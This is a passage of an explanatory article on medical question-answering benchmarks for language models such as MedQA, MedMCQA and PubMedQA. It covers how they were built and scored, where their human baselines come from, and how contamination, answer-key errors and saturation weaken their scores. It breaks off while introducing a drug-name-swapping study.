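# Medical question-answering benchmarks: how they are built, and how contamination, answer-key errors and saturation weaken them

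## What a medical question-answering benchmark is and how its score is read

A medical question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with a scoring rule and an answer key, which lists the answers recorded as correct. Researchers use it to compare language models, which are programs, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produce text in reply to text. Most of the questions come from examinations for doctors or from the abstracts of medical papers. Most are also multiple choice, so a computer can mark thousands of them cheaply. The result is usually a single percentage, used as a proxy for the model's clinical knowledge, which is much harder to measure.

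### One question, from prompt to mark

Here is an invented question with the shape of those in the licensing-exam benchmarks.

> A 24-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with palpitations that began suddenly 40 minutes ago. She has no other illnesses and takes no medicines. Her blood pressure is 118/74 mm Hg and her pulse is 190 per minute. An electrocardiogram shows a regular, narrow-complex tachycardia with no visible P waves. Vagal manoeuvres have no effect. Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?
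>
> (A) Synchronised electrical cardioversion
>
> (B) Intravenous adenosine
>
> (C) Oral warfarin
>
> (D) Emergency coronary angiography
>
> Recorded answer: B

The patient's heart is racing but her blood pressure is stable, so doctors try a drug that briefly interrupts the faulty circuit before they try an electric shock. The model receives everything except the last line.

Researchers can get an answer from a model in several ways. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, ended every prompt with "Answer:" and counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most likely to come next as its choice. This method gives the model no room to work through the case. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, therefore compared a direct prompt with a two-stage one. In the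 first stage, the cue "Let's think step by step" leads the model to write out its reasoning. In the second, a line such as "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is" leads it to give a letter.

Either kind of prompt can begin with a few solved questions as examples (few-shot prompting) or with none (zero-shot). Researchers can also put the same question to the model many times and take the most common answer. Liévin and colleagues drew up to 100 replies per question. If 61 of 100 replies end in B, B is taken as the answer, and 0.61 estimates the probability the model assigns to it. A score therefore depends on the prompt and the number of attempts as well as the model, so scores obtained with different prompts or numbers of attempts are not strictly comparable.

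Marking is usually simple: software compares the model's letter with the key. But Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, noticed that models were losing marks for correct answers in an unexpected format, such as a full paragraph when the prompt had asked for something brief. Smaller models and medically fine-tuned ones gave such answers more often, so strict marking would have penalised them more for reasons unrelated to medicine. The *Medmarks* grading function accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. It ignores differences in capitalisation and punctuation and tries to allow for negation, as when a reply mentions an option only to reject it.

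Free-text answers need a different grading method, because "adenosine", "IV adenosine 6 mg" and a sentence recommending the drug are all correct. The usual solution is a model judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) reran multiple-choice questions with the options removed and used a judge to check whether each reply gave the same answer as the key. For longer replies, where no single phrase is the answer, a judge can grade against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

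### The benchmarks that recur

Seven names come up again and again. The years in the table are those of the papers that introduced them.

| Benchmark | Year | Where the questions come from | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 2019 | Abstracts of biomedical research papers | Yes, no or maybe, with the abstract supplied |
| MedQA | 2020 | Medical licensing examinations; the English part is American | Four options, mostly patient cases |
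| MMLU, medical subjects | 2020 | Practice and course questions free online | Four options |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | Indian postgraduate entrance examinations | Four options, mostly short factual questions |
| MedBullets | 2025 | A question bank for US licensing candidates | Four or five options, patient cases |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | Question collections used by licensing candidates | Multiple choice, partly with images |
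| HealthBench | 2025 | Mostly conversations between patients and a model | Free text, graded by a model judge |

MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects, from law to elementary mathematics. Medical researchers normally use six of them: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. PubMedQA differs from the other older sets because the model gets an abstract with its conclusion removed and has to infer the conclusion. This is closer to reading comprehension than MedQA, where the model has to supply the medical knowledge itself, so a good score on PubMedQA is evidence of a different skill.

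The first four datasets in the table became prominent through Google's work. In December 2022, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* that there was no standard way to evaluate a model across a breadth of medical tasks. They combined these four multiple-choice sets with three others under the name MultiMedQA. The other three asked for free-text answers to questions from the public: LiveQA, with questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine; MedicationQA, about medicines; and HealthSearchQA, a new set of 3,375 common health searches. The paper also described a method for prompting models. Clinicians helped write the worked examples in the prompts, and for the multiple-choice sets the team sampled several answers and took the majority.

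Singhal and colleagues did not think multiple-choice accuracy was enough. For the free-text sets, they had clinicians rate answers on twelve points, including agreement with scientific consensus, missing content and the likelihood of harm, and had lay readers judge whether an answer was helpful. This part of the collection has been used less widely. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, call MultiMedQA the most commonly reported medical benchmark but list only the four multiple-choice sets as its contents. The likely reason is that anyone can download an answer key and run a script, but it is hard to assemble nine clinicians, the number Singhal and colleagues used, for every new model.

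### Reading the percentage

Accuracy is the number of questions a model gets right divided by the number it is asked. Researchers usually compute it on the test split, the part of a dataset held back from training and kept for scoring. MedQA's English test split has 1,273 questions, so each is worth just under 0.08 of a percentage point. Some papers use a different split, so it is worth checking which one a score comes from. MedMCQA's makers keep the test answers private, and both Liévin and colleagues and Nananukul and Kejriwal scored models on its validation split, a second held-back portion whose answers are public.

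A percentage score means little until it is compared with what a model could score without any medical knowledge. With four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average, which is called the chance level. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 60% corresponds to a *k* of about 47%. This correction is only a rough guide, because real candidates rule out bad options before guessing. PubMedQA has three possible answers, so blind guessing would earn about 33%, but 55.2% of its labelled questions have the answer "yes" (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), and a program that always answered "yes" would score about 55%. A score of 60% is therefore poor on PubMedQA, although people describe the same score on MedQA as a pass.

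That pass mark comes from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, called Steps. Its organisers say that candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice items correctly to pass, though the exact figure varies by Step and by version of the paper. Writers on MedQA have adopted the 60% figure; for MedMCQA, Liévin and colleagues list a pass mark of 50%. Scoring 60% on MedQA is not the same as passing the exam, because MedQA mixes all three Steps, includes questions from mock tests as well as real ones, and has no equivalent of the case simulations that also count towards a Step 3 result.

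The expert baseline, the human score that a benchmark's authors report for comparison, needs even more care. Liévin and colleagues list 87% for MedQA, 90% for MedMCQA and 78% for PubMedQA, and Nananukul and Kejriwal were still using the same three figures in 2026. They describe quite different people:

- The 90% is an average for "merit candidates" in the Indian entrance examinations, according to Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*. These are the successful applicants for postgraduate places, and they sat the examinations rather than the benchmark.
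- The 78% is the accuracy of a single human on PubMedQA. The dataset's two annotators were medical students.
- The 87% has no source in MedQA itself. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, the paper that introduced MedQA, chose not to give a human score, because the best students get nearly full marks and the worst fail. The number does match an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues for candidates at the 95th percentile of the US licensing examinations, and if that is its origin it too describes people who never sat the benchmark.

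*MedXpertQA* (2025) adds a fourth kind of expert. Its baseline, labelled "Expert (Pre-Licensed)", pools the recorded answers of senior medical students and trainees who were still preparing for examinations such as the USMLE. MedBullets has no published human baseline. None of these figures comes from a panel of practising specialists working through the benchmark, so readers should check which experts a claim of "above expert level" refers to.

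### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to announce models. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Google's successor to the 2022 work, presented Med-PaLM 2. The paper's best MedQA score came from a version of the model fine-tuned on MedQA alone, not from the version the team had prepared to answer the public's questions. The paper reports this, but a headline with one model name and one percentage would leave it out.

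Researchers use the scores to choose a model to build on or to check whether a new training method has helped. Many do this with leaderboards, public tables that rank models by score. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) covers several medical leaderboards, including PubMedQA's, which uses 500 test questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that patient records generally cannot leave a hospital's control, which often restricts a clinical team to a model small enough to run on the hospital's own machines. The team then needs to know how far such a model falls behind the largest ones, and a benchmark looks like an easy way to find out. This argument is about what hospitals need, and it doesn't show how they buy models.

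The most ambitious use of a benchmark score is to claim that a model has reached the level of a doctor. This use depends most on the score being valid, since it requires that the questions be new to the model, the answer key be correct, and the human score used for comparison come from an appropriate group of people. An error that affects two models equally is tolerable when choosing between them for a research project, but it undermines a claim that either has expert ability.

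### Contamination, key errors and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Suppose a revision website had printed the question about the racing heart, with its answer, and a developer had collected that site along with the rest of the web. The model might then answer "adenosine" because the wording is familiar, without interpreting the electrocardiogram. Contamination usually raises the score above what the model would get on fresh questions of the same difficulty, but it may not if the copy gives a different answer from the key or the model retained nothing of it. Memorisation, the ability to reproduce a specific text from training, is therefore distinct from contamination and needs its own tests. Contamination does the most damage when it affects some models more than others, because a model whose developer happened to collect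 the website can then outscore a better one whose developer did not. A model with web access can also find the question online during the test, which is called search-time contamination.

A key error is a question whose recorded answer is wrong or out of date. Other questions are flawed because they lack information or have more than one defensible answer. The example would be flawed in this way if it left out the blood pressure, since the electric shock would be the right choice for a patient in a state of collapse. Flawed questions lower the attainable maximum, which is the score a flawless candidate would get. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, 30 have a wrong key and another 40 have two equally good answers, only one of them in the key. The flawless candidate loses all of the 30 and, on average, half of the 40, and so scores 95%. A model that scores 93% on that test is close to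 perfect, although someone who saw only the score would think it gets one question in fourteen wrong. A score of 98% is more worrying, because the model must have matched some of the wrong keys, which is easiest if they were in its training data.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are so close to the highest attainable score, or to each other, that the differences no longer show which model is better. This can happen even when the scores are accurate and the questions have no errors. If three models score 93.9%, 94.2% and 94.5% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, about four questions separate each from the next, and a change of prompt could reverse the order. Scores on a saturated benchmark can still distinguish weak models from strong ones, so the benchmark may be useful to a hospital evaluating small models even if it is useless to a developer comparing its two best systems.

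## Building a test from examinations and from research papers

The older medical benchmarks contain almost no questions written specifically for them. They draw on examination material, which comes with options and a marked answer, or research abstracts, which come with a conclusion. Borrowing makes a large test cheap to build, but the test inherits any faults in the source text. Builders can introduce more faults at every later step, as they remove duplicates, drop questions that need a picture, set the number of options, split the data, settle the answer key and find a human score.

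| Benchmark | Immediate source of the questions | Size | Questions usually scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | Three study websites | 12,723 | 1,273 (test split) |
| MedMCQA | Mock tests, plus past papers of two Indian entrance examinations | 193,155 | 4,183 (validation split), or a sample of 1,000 |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | Free practice and course questions | Part of a set of 15,908 | 1,089 |
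| MedBullets | Links that a study website posted on X | 308 | All |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of papers with a question as their title | 1,000 with expert labels | 500 (test split) |

### Are MedQA's questions real licensing questions?

Judging by the paper that introduced MedQA, most of its questions did not come from real licensing examinations. However, Liévin and colleagues call it a set of historical questions from the US licensing examination, and Nananukul and Kejriwal give its source simply as "US licensing exam". The main text of the MedQA paper can be read that way, because Jin and colleagues write there that they collected questions from the national board examination and included both real exams and mock tests.

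According to the appendix of the MedQA paper, the team "scraped several websites that provide the question banks" for the English questions, and a table lists three: Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. All three are study platforms for candidates, and none belongs to the examination's organisers. The team downloaded papers from an official examination site only for the Taiwanese part of MedQA. The English questions are therefore best described as USMLE-style. A few official sample items may have reached the dataset through the three platforms, but they can't be identified from the paper.

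This is another reason not to treat 60% on MedQA as a pass. An examining board sets a pass mark for its own papers, and nobody has shown that MedQA's questions, which come from three question banks, are equally hard. There is some evidence that sets of practice questions for the same examination can differ too much in difficulty to share a pass mark. MMLU's professional medicine subject also consists of practice questions for the US examination. When Liévin and colleagues tested Codex, an older OpenAI model, on both sets with the same style of prompt, it scored 70.1% on the MMLU questions and 56.6% on MedQA.

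The other exam-based sets have similarly mixed origins. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate and undergraduate students collect questions by hand from free online sources, including university course material and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Each subject had to have at least 100 test questions. The six medical subjects together have 1,089 questions, according to *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on a system that looks up evidence before it answers.

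Pal and colleagues built MedMCQA from past examination questions and mock tests. They collected the past questions, which go back to 1991, from official websites. These questions come from the AIIMS and NEET entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training in India. About 95% of the dataset comes from mock tests by medical professionals, collected from open websites and books. The real examination questions are kept for scoring models, so MedMCQA can more accurately be described as a test on real examination questions than MedQA can.

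The questions in MedBullets come from the Medbullets site, which also supplied questions for MedQA. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected the 308 free questions that the site linked to on X and that were public from April 2022 to December 2023. They report that none of these questions, all in the style of USMLE Steps 2 and 3, appears in MedQA. The company chose which questions to advertise, so the 308 are not a random sample of its bank.

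GPT-4 scored lower on MedBullets (66.2%) than on MedQA (78.6%), with four options per question in both. Chen and colleagues suspected that MedQA's easier Step 1 questions might explain the gap, so they divided its test split into 679 Step 1 questions and 594 from Steps 2 and 3. GPT-4 did about equally well on both parts (77.8% and 79.6%), so the Step 1 questions don't explain its gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that the newer questions are harder. But the models may instead have been trained on more of the MedQA questions than the newer ones, and accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

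### Removing duplicates and questions that need a picture

Question banks often contain questions copied from other banks and from past exams, so a scrape of several sites will contain repeats. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates from MedQA, but their paper doesn't define a duplicate. If they removed only exact matches, a copied question with the patient's age changed from 54 to 57 would have stayed in the dataset.

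After deleting exact duplicates, Pal and colleagues compared every pair of questions by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They kept any question with a similarity above 0.9 to another out of the validation and test splits. The usual way to calculate such a similarity is to divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from one.

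The rule can exclude distinct questions and keep paraphrases, as an invented example shows. Two character edits turn "Which ECG change is typical of hyperkalaemia?" (too much potassium) into a question about hypokalaemia (too little). The two questions have different answers, but their similarity is about 0.96, so the rule excludes the second. "What does the ECG show when serum potassium is high?" means the same as the original but scores far below 0.9, so it stays in. Character matching is fast enough to run over nearly 200,000 questions, but catching paraphrases also requires a comparison of meaning, and then someone to read the borderline pairs.

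A question about an X-ray is flawed in a text-only test because the model never receives the image. Pal and colleagues removed questions that relied on images or tables, and also used a hand-made list of forbidden words that included "graph", "map", "equation" and "India". Such a list can exclude a usable question that mentions a graph in passing, yet miss one that reads "What is the most likely diagnosis?" under a photograph that the scraper never saved. The ban on "India" was presumably aimed at questions about local statistics or programmes, and it leaves the test with slightly less India-specific content than the original examinations.

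Chen and colleagues write that they "excluded images" from their data, which include MedBullets and 1,524 difficult cases from a quiz feature in the medical journal JAMA. For the JAMA cases, this seems to mean that they dropped the pictures and kept the questions. If they did the same with MedBullets, some of its 308 questions may lack a finding that the candidate was meant to see. Nananukul and Kejriwal scored only 303 of the MedBullets questions and do not explain why they left out five.

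Pal and colleagues also ran a commercial proofreading tool over every question, option and explanation, with human supervision. The tool presumably fixed many typing errors, but automatic correction can also introduce errors in a text full of drug names that differ by a letter or two, and the supervisors had 193,155 items to cover.

### Four options or five

In the usual version of MedQA, each English question has four options. The original questions had more, but Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each and shuffled the rest to stay within fair use. A five-option version also circulates, so anyone reporting a MedQA score needs to specify the version.

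Deleting one of the five options raises the expected score from blind guessing from 20% to 25%, but models gain more than guessing would explain. Chen and colleagues ran seven models on both versions, and all seven scored higher with four options, by 3.0 to 6.8 percentage points. GPT-4 rose 4.4 points, from 74.2% to 78.6%. If it had known some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would have gained only about 1.6 points.

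A likely reason is that models, like students, choose wrong options that seem plausible, and deleting an option at random makes the test easier by sometimes removing one of these. GPT-4 got about 26% of the five-option questions wrong. Deleting one of the four wrong options at random would remove the one it had chosen about a quarter of the time, or on 6.5% of all questions. If it then chose the right answer in two-thirds of those cases, its score would rise by 4.3 points, close to the rise that Chen and colleagues measured. A builder who has to remove an option can avoid most of this effect by removing the one that the fewest candidates choose, if the source records their choices.

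The order of the options matters too. Liévin and colleagues report that A is the right answer to 353 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions and D to only 265, so a program that always chose A would score 27.7%, while one that always chose D would score 20.8%. Real models also favor some letters. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered D 414 times when prompted to answer without reasoning first. When Liévin and colleagues reshuffled the options, the model still overused D, but its accuracy barely changed, from 46.0% to 46.5%. The imbalance had little effect in this case, and test builders can avoid it by making each letter the right answer equally often.

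### Splitting, and keeping the key secret

Developers may train on one part of a dataset and report scores on another, so the builder has to decide how to split the questions. Jin and colleagues split MedQA's questions at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. A random split gives the parts similar difficulty, but it can also separate related questions. If a question bank has six questions on the same rare disease, some will probably land in the training split and others in the test split, and a model fine-tuned on the training questions will have an advantage on the related test questions. This affects only models that have trained on MedQA's training split, but those include the version of Med-PaLM 2 with the highest MedQA score in the Med-PaLM 2 paper.

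Pal and colleagues split MedMCQA by examination to avoid this. All the mock tests went into training, the NEET questions became the validation split, and the AIIMS questions became the test split. (The paper's text swaps the sizes of the last two. Its statistics table lists 4,183 questions for validation and 6,150 for test, and later users' figures agree with the table.) The design resembles a student practising on mock papers before sitting the real one. But people who write mock tests study past papers, so the training split probably contains reworded versions of real questions that character matching would miss.

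Keeping MedMCQA's test answers private protects them, but researchers then have to submit their models' answers for scoring. Few do so, and many instead use the validation split, whose answers are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal reused the 1,000 validation questions that Liévin and colleagues had sampled, so that the scores would be comparable.

The two splits also differ. Pal and colleagues argue that the AIIMS questions, which make up the test split, are harder because they are longer and use a larger vocabulary. But in their own table, questions average 9.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test split and 14.1 in validation. The test split may have a larger vocabulary only because it has more questions. In the results that Liévin and colleagues collected, models tend to score higher on the hidden test. Codex's best method got 62.7% there and 59.7% on the validation sample.

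None of these teams split its questions by date, which would have let later researchers choose questions newer than a model's training cutoff. MedBullets comes closest, since all its questions date from 2022 and 2023, but this no longer helps with current models. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested were released after the last of the questions went online.

### Taking over the answer key

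The builder of an exam-based benchmark normally copies the answer key along with the questions, which is the main way this approach saves work. The builder then assumes that whoever wrote each question marked the right option, and that the answer is still right years later. Editors of a commercial question bank can correct errors when paying customers complain about them, but a copy scraped earlier won't include those corrections.

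Jin and colleagues collected 18 English textbooks for models to search, and had two people with medical degrees check whether the books contained enough evidence to answer 100 sampled questions. They found enough for 88. Because this was a check of the textbooks, it provides little evidence about whether the recorded answers are right. Pal and colleagues dropped questions with no best answer, which removes some ambiguous questions but keeps those whose recorded answer is clear but wrong. Finding out how many such errors remain would require re-marking the questions.

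Unlike MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets include a written explanation of each answer. This makes re-marking easier, because a reviewer can see why the author chose the answer and whether the reason still holds.

### Turning an abstract into a question

PubMedQA, led by Qiao Jin (not the Di Jin who led MedQA), is built from research papers rather than examinations. Jin and colleagues noticed that about 760,000 articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, have a question as their title. About 120,000 of these also have an abstract in labelled parts, such as methods, results and conclusions. In these articles, the researchers ask a question in the title and answer it in the abstract, so a test builder only has to separate the two.

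One of the paper's own examples shows how:

- **Question.** The title of the article: "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Statins lower cholesterol, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that often follows heart surgery.
- **Context.** The abstract without its conclusion. It covers 221 patients who had bypass surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation followed in 16% of those who took statins and 33% of those who did not (p = 0.005).
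- **Held back.** The conclusion, in which the researchers wrote that statins before surgery seem to reduce atrial fibrillation.
- **Recorded answer.** Yes.

Answering correctly requires recognizing that the abstract compares two groups, that 16% is lower than 33%, that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance, and that fewer cases means "yes" to a question about reducing them. Jin and colleagues examined 200 questions and found that 96.5% required reasoning about quantities. But in 75.5% of the questions, the abstract also interprets the numbers in words. The statin abstract describes the rate as "significantly lower" in the statin group, so a model could get to "yes" from that phrase without using the percentages.

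The recorded "yes" means only that this paper's results support that answer. It would remain correct even if a large trial later found that statins make no difference, because the question is about the abstract.

Only 1,000 PubMedQA questions have human labels, which two medical students supplied. The students first screened titles and rejected about half (1,091 of 2,173) because they couldn't be answered yes, no or maybe. One rejected title was "Otolaryngology externships and the match: Productive or futile?" For each remaining question, one student read the whole abstract and the other read it without the conclusion. Answers they agreed on went into the key. They discussed the others and dropped any question they still couldn't agree on. Half of the 1,000 questions became the test split.

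A program labelled a further 211,300 questions. It found papers whose titles are statements, turned each title into a question and took the answer from the verb. "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome" becomes "Do spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict…?", with the answer "yes". A title containing "do not" gives "no". Nobody read the abstracts. Because researchers tend to put positive findings in their titles, 92.8% of these answers are "yes", and none is "maybe". A program that always answered "yes" would therefore score 92.8%, but Jin and colleagues meant this set only for training. A third set, of 61,200 titles that were already questions, has no labels.

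### Why "maybe" is hard to mark

Annotators followed written rules, answering "yes" if the study found a significant difference in the direction of the question and "no" if it found none. They answered "maybe" if the paper described conditions under which the claim holds and others under which it doesn't, or if the question in the title covered several treatments and only some worked. Jin and colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, "maybe" would fit most research questions, and that they had to restrict it to keep the task from becoming trivial.

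The rules overlap, however. Suppose the statin study had found a clear benefit overall, but a breakdown by age showed it only in patients over 70. The answer could be "yes", because the overall difference is significant, or "maybe", because the claim holds only for some patients. Two careful readers could choose differently without misreading the abstract. The rule for "no" is also debatable, because a small study can miss a real effect, and many statisticians would call that result inconclusive.

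The published accuracies show roughly how often the two annotators disagreed. On the 500 test questions, the annotator who saw the conclusions matched the final key 90.4% of the time and the one who did not matched it 78.0% of the time, which leaves 48 and 110 errors. When the two agreed, their answer became the key, so every error comes from a question on which they disagreed. They must therefore have disagreed on between 110 and 158 questions, or 22% to 32% of the test. Much of this is because one annotator had less to read, but even the one who saw the researchers' conclusions differed from the key on nearly one question in ten.

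Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the labels may be wrong. They multiply the two annotators' error rates (9.6% and 22%) and halve the result, because each question has two wrong answers and annotators who both err will pick the same one about half the time. This assumes that their errors are independent, but an abstract that misleads one medical student will often mislead another, so the true figure is probably higher. The estimate also leaves out cases where the discussion ended on the wrong answer.

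About 11% of the expert-labelled questions have the answer "maybe". A model that never gave that answer could still reach about 89% accuracy, well above the human figure of 78%, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model can recognise mixed evidence. Jin and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which scores performance on "yes", "no" and "maybe" separately and weights the three equally. The annotator without the conclusions had a macro-F1 of 72.2%, compared with 23.7% for a program that always answers "yes".

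### The people behind 87%, 90% and 78%

A human score for a benchmark should come from a known group of people who answered the same questions under stated conditions. Of the three human baselines in common use, only PubMedQA's comes close to meeting this standard.

The 87% expert score for MedQA probably comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate for candidates at the 95th percentile, for which they cite no source. Liévin and colleagues list 87% as the expert score for both MedQA and MMLU's licensing questions, which supports this origin. But Codex's scores on the two sets differ by 13 points, which suggests that a single expert score fits them only loosely.

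A candidate at the 95th percentile is unusually good. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* estimates that the average candidate scores about 78% on Step 1, 82% on the Step 2 knowledge test and 76% on Step 3. These estimates are also rough, since the paper starts from pass marks on the examination's own three-digit scale and doesn't explain how it converts them to percentages. If they are about right, 87% is 5 to 11 points above the average candidate.

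For MedMCQA, Pal and colleagues report an average of 90% for merit candidates but give no source, year or number of candidates. They state the average in "marks", which equal the share of right answers only if the examiners deduct nothing for wrong ones. The candidates also sat complete papers, including the questions with images that the benchmark leaves out.

The human score of 78% on PubMedQA comes from one annotator who, under the same conditions as a model, read the abstracts without their conclusions. But the same annotator helped to write the answer key, which inflates the score. Jin and colleagues call the result a lower bound on human performance, because several annotators together usually do better than one.

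These differences affect published conclusions. Nananukul and Kejriwal compare their best model's scores with the three human baselines and find that it is clearly above expert level on MedQA (94.7%), slightly above on PubMedQA (81.6%) and below on MedMCQA (83.8%). They are careful about the uncertainty in the models' scores but treat the human figures as exact. The PubMedQA baseline is one student, whom the model beat by 3.6 points. The MedMCQA result depends on an unsourced baseline and would reverse if merit candidates actually averaged 83%. They also combine the three human figures, weighted by the number of questions, into a single expert reference of 86.5%, which does not describe any group of people.

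Test builders can get better data on human performance. The *MedXpertQA* baseline uses examinee records with at least 500 responses for a large portion of the questions. Study websites already collect such records, so a builder who licenses questions from one, instead of scraping them, could also ask for the response data.

### Choosing between the two routes

Examination questions are much cheaper to collect than questions built from research papers, because somebody else has already written the case, the wrong options and the key, and a script can gather thousands in a short time. PubMedQA's annotators had to screen 2,173 titles and read about a thousand abstracts twice to get 500 test questions. A program labelled 211,300 more at almost no cost, but the result is unfit for scoring, so anyone who wants a literature-based test of reasonable quality has to pay human readers.

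Neither route produces very realistic questions. Of 100 sampled English questions in MedQA, 98 describe a patient, but the question writer has already decided which findings matter and made sure that one option is best. Chen and colleagues object that such questions rely on textbook knowledge, while doctors need help most with patients who don't fit the textbook. PubMedQA uses questions that researchers really asked, and doctors do need to judge whether results support a claim. However, a doctor reading an abstract would normally see its conclusion too.

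Both kinds of source are widely available on the web. Question banks publish their questions with the answers, and MedBullets questions were advertised on social media. PubMed is open to everyone, and its abstracts include the conclusions that PubMedQA hides. The best model in the PubMedQA paper was a version of BioBERT, which had already been trained on PubMed abstracts, so its training data very probably included many of the hidden conclusions. PubMed doesn't contain the labels "yes", "no" and "maybe", but a model that has memorized a conclusion can easily infer the label from it. Using recent material reduces exposure for both kinds of test, but only until the next generation of models is trained.

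An examination key records what its author believed to be the best medical practice, so it can be wrong from the start or go out of date when guidelines change. PubMedQA's key records what one abstract supports, which new research can't change. Its weakness is that it relies on two students' judgement of borderline cases.

That advantage disappears when researchers remove the abstract, as some now do to test systems that search for their own evidence. *SEMA-RAG* and *MedCite* (2025) both use PubMedQA this way, the latter to test whether models can back up medical answers with citations. One question reads "Is anorectal endosonography valuable?", and the recorded answer is "yes". Without the abstract, a reader can't tell which patients, purpose or comparison the question refers to. A system that finds newer and better evidence against the procedure would be marked wrong.

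## Searching the training data for test questions

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for the test questions. The search takes little compute, but the result depends heavily on how much shared text counts as a match. Two published searches found matches for 0.9% and 99.2% of MedQA's test questions. They covered different training corpora, but much of the gap probably comes from how they defined a match.

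### How the search works

The searcher first normalises the test questions and the training data, for example by putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation, so that trivial differences don't hide a copy. The searcher then cuts each question into overlapping runs of *n* words or characters, known as n-grams, and looks up each one in the training data. A question counts as matched if the number of n-grams found reaches a set threshold. Finally, the searcher compares the model's accuracy on matched and unmatched questions.

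An invented question might read, "A 45-year-old man comes to the physician because of a painful, swollen big toe. Which drug should he avoid?" Once normalised, it has 21 words, which make 14 runs of eight words (words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9, and so on). The table shows what a search would find if the training data contained one of three texts.

| Text in the training data | 8-word runs found | Any 8-word run | At least 80% of 8-word runs | Any 13-word run |
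|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 14 of 14 | Match | Match | Match |
| A copy with "great toe" for "big toe" | 7 of 14 | Match | No match | Match |
| Another case that opens "A 45-year-old man comes to the physician because of a persistent cough" | 5 of 14 | Match | No match | No match |

If a test had three questions, one in each of these situations, the number flagged as appearing in the training data would be three, one or two, depending on the rule. Two is correct, because the question about the man with the cough describes a different patient and shares only a stock opening with the training text. The 13-word rule gives that count, but it would miss a copy with a word changed in every line, and it can't detect a question of 12 words, which has no 13-word runs.

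Some researchers grade how much of a question turns up instead of giving a yes or no. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Infini-gram mini*, a tool for searching very large collections of text. They search for runs of 50 characters from each question, with a new run starting at each word. They call a question clean if less than 20% of its runs turn up, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. By these cut-offs, the copy with "great toe" and the question about the man with the cough would both be only suspicious.

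### The search behind Med-PaLM 2

Google could search its own model's training data for test questions, and *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* reports that search. The team counted a question as matched if all of it, or at least 512 consecutive characters, appeared in any document used to train the base model. They left out the answer options because websites print them in different orders and formats, so a search that included them would have missed real copies.

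| Test set | Matched questions | Accuracy on matched | Accuracy on unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 91.7% | 85.3% |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21%) | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| MMLU, six medical subjects pooled | 326 of 1,089 (30%) | 91.7% | 87.3% |

Within MMLU, the matched share ranged from 21% in clinical knowledge to 48% in medical genetics. The model did better on matched questions in six of the nine sets, counting the six MMLU subjects separately, but only the MedMCQA difference was statistically significant (4.6 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 7.7). Most of the other sets had too few matched questions for a useful comparison. For example, the 91.7% accuracy on matched MedQA questions is based on 11 right answers out of 12.

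Pooling the MMLU subjects gives a larger sample, in which the model scores 4.4 points higher on matched questions than on the rest. Part of this gap exists because matches are common in subjects where the model does well anyway, such as biology. Adjusting for the mix of subjects reduces the gap to about 3 points, which could still be due to chance. Even the MedMCQA difference has little effect on the headline score, which would fall from 71.5% to 70.5% if all 893 matched questions were dropped.

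The team repeated the search with runs of 120 characters. The matched share of MedQA rose from 0.9% to 11.15%, or about 142 questions, and the matched share of medical genetics rose to 56%. The accuracy differences stayed similar, and again only one was significant. The conclusion held with twelve times as many MedQA matches, which is reassuring, though some of the extra matches may be stock phrases, which would dilute any real effect. The search covered only the base model's training data. Google then fine-tuned the model on the training splits of MedQA and MedMCQA, which may contain near-copies of the test questions.

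### Swapping the drug names

Academic researchers rarely have access to a company's training data, but they can search the few large corpora that are public. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined such a search with a test of models on an altered dataset called RABBITS.

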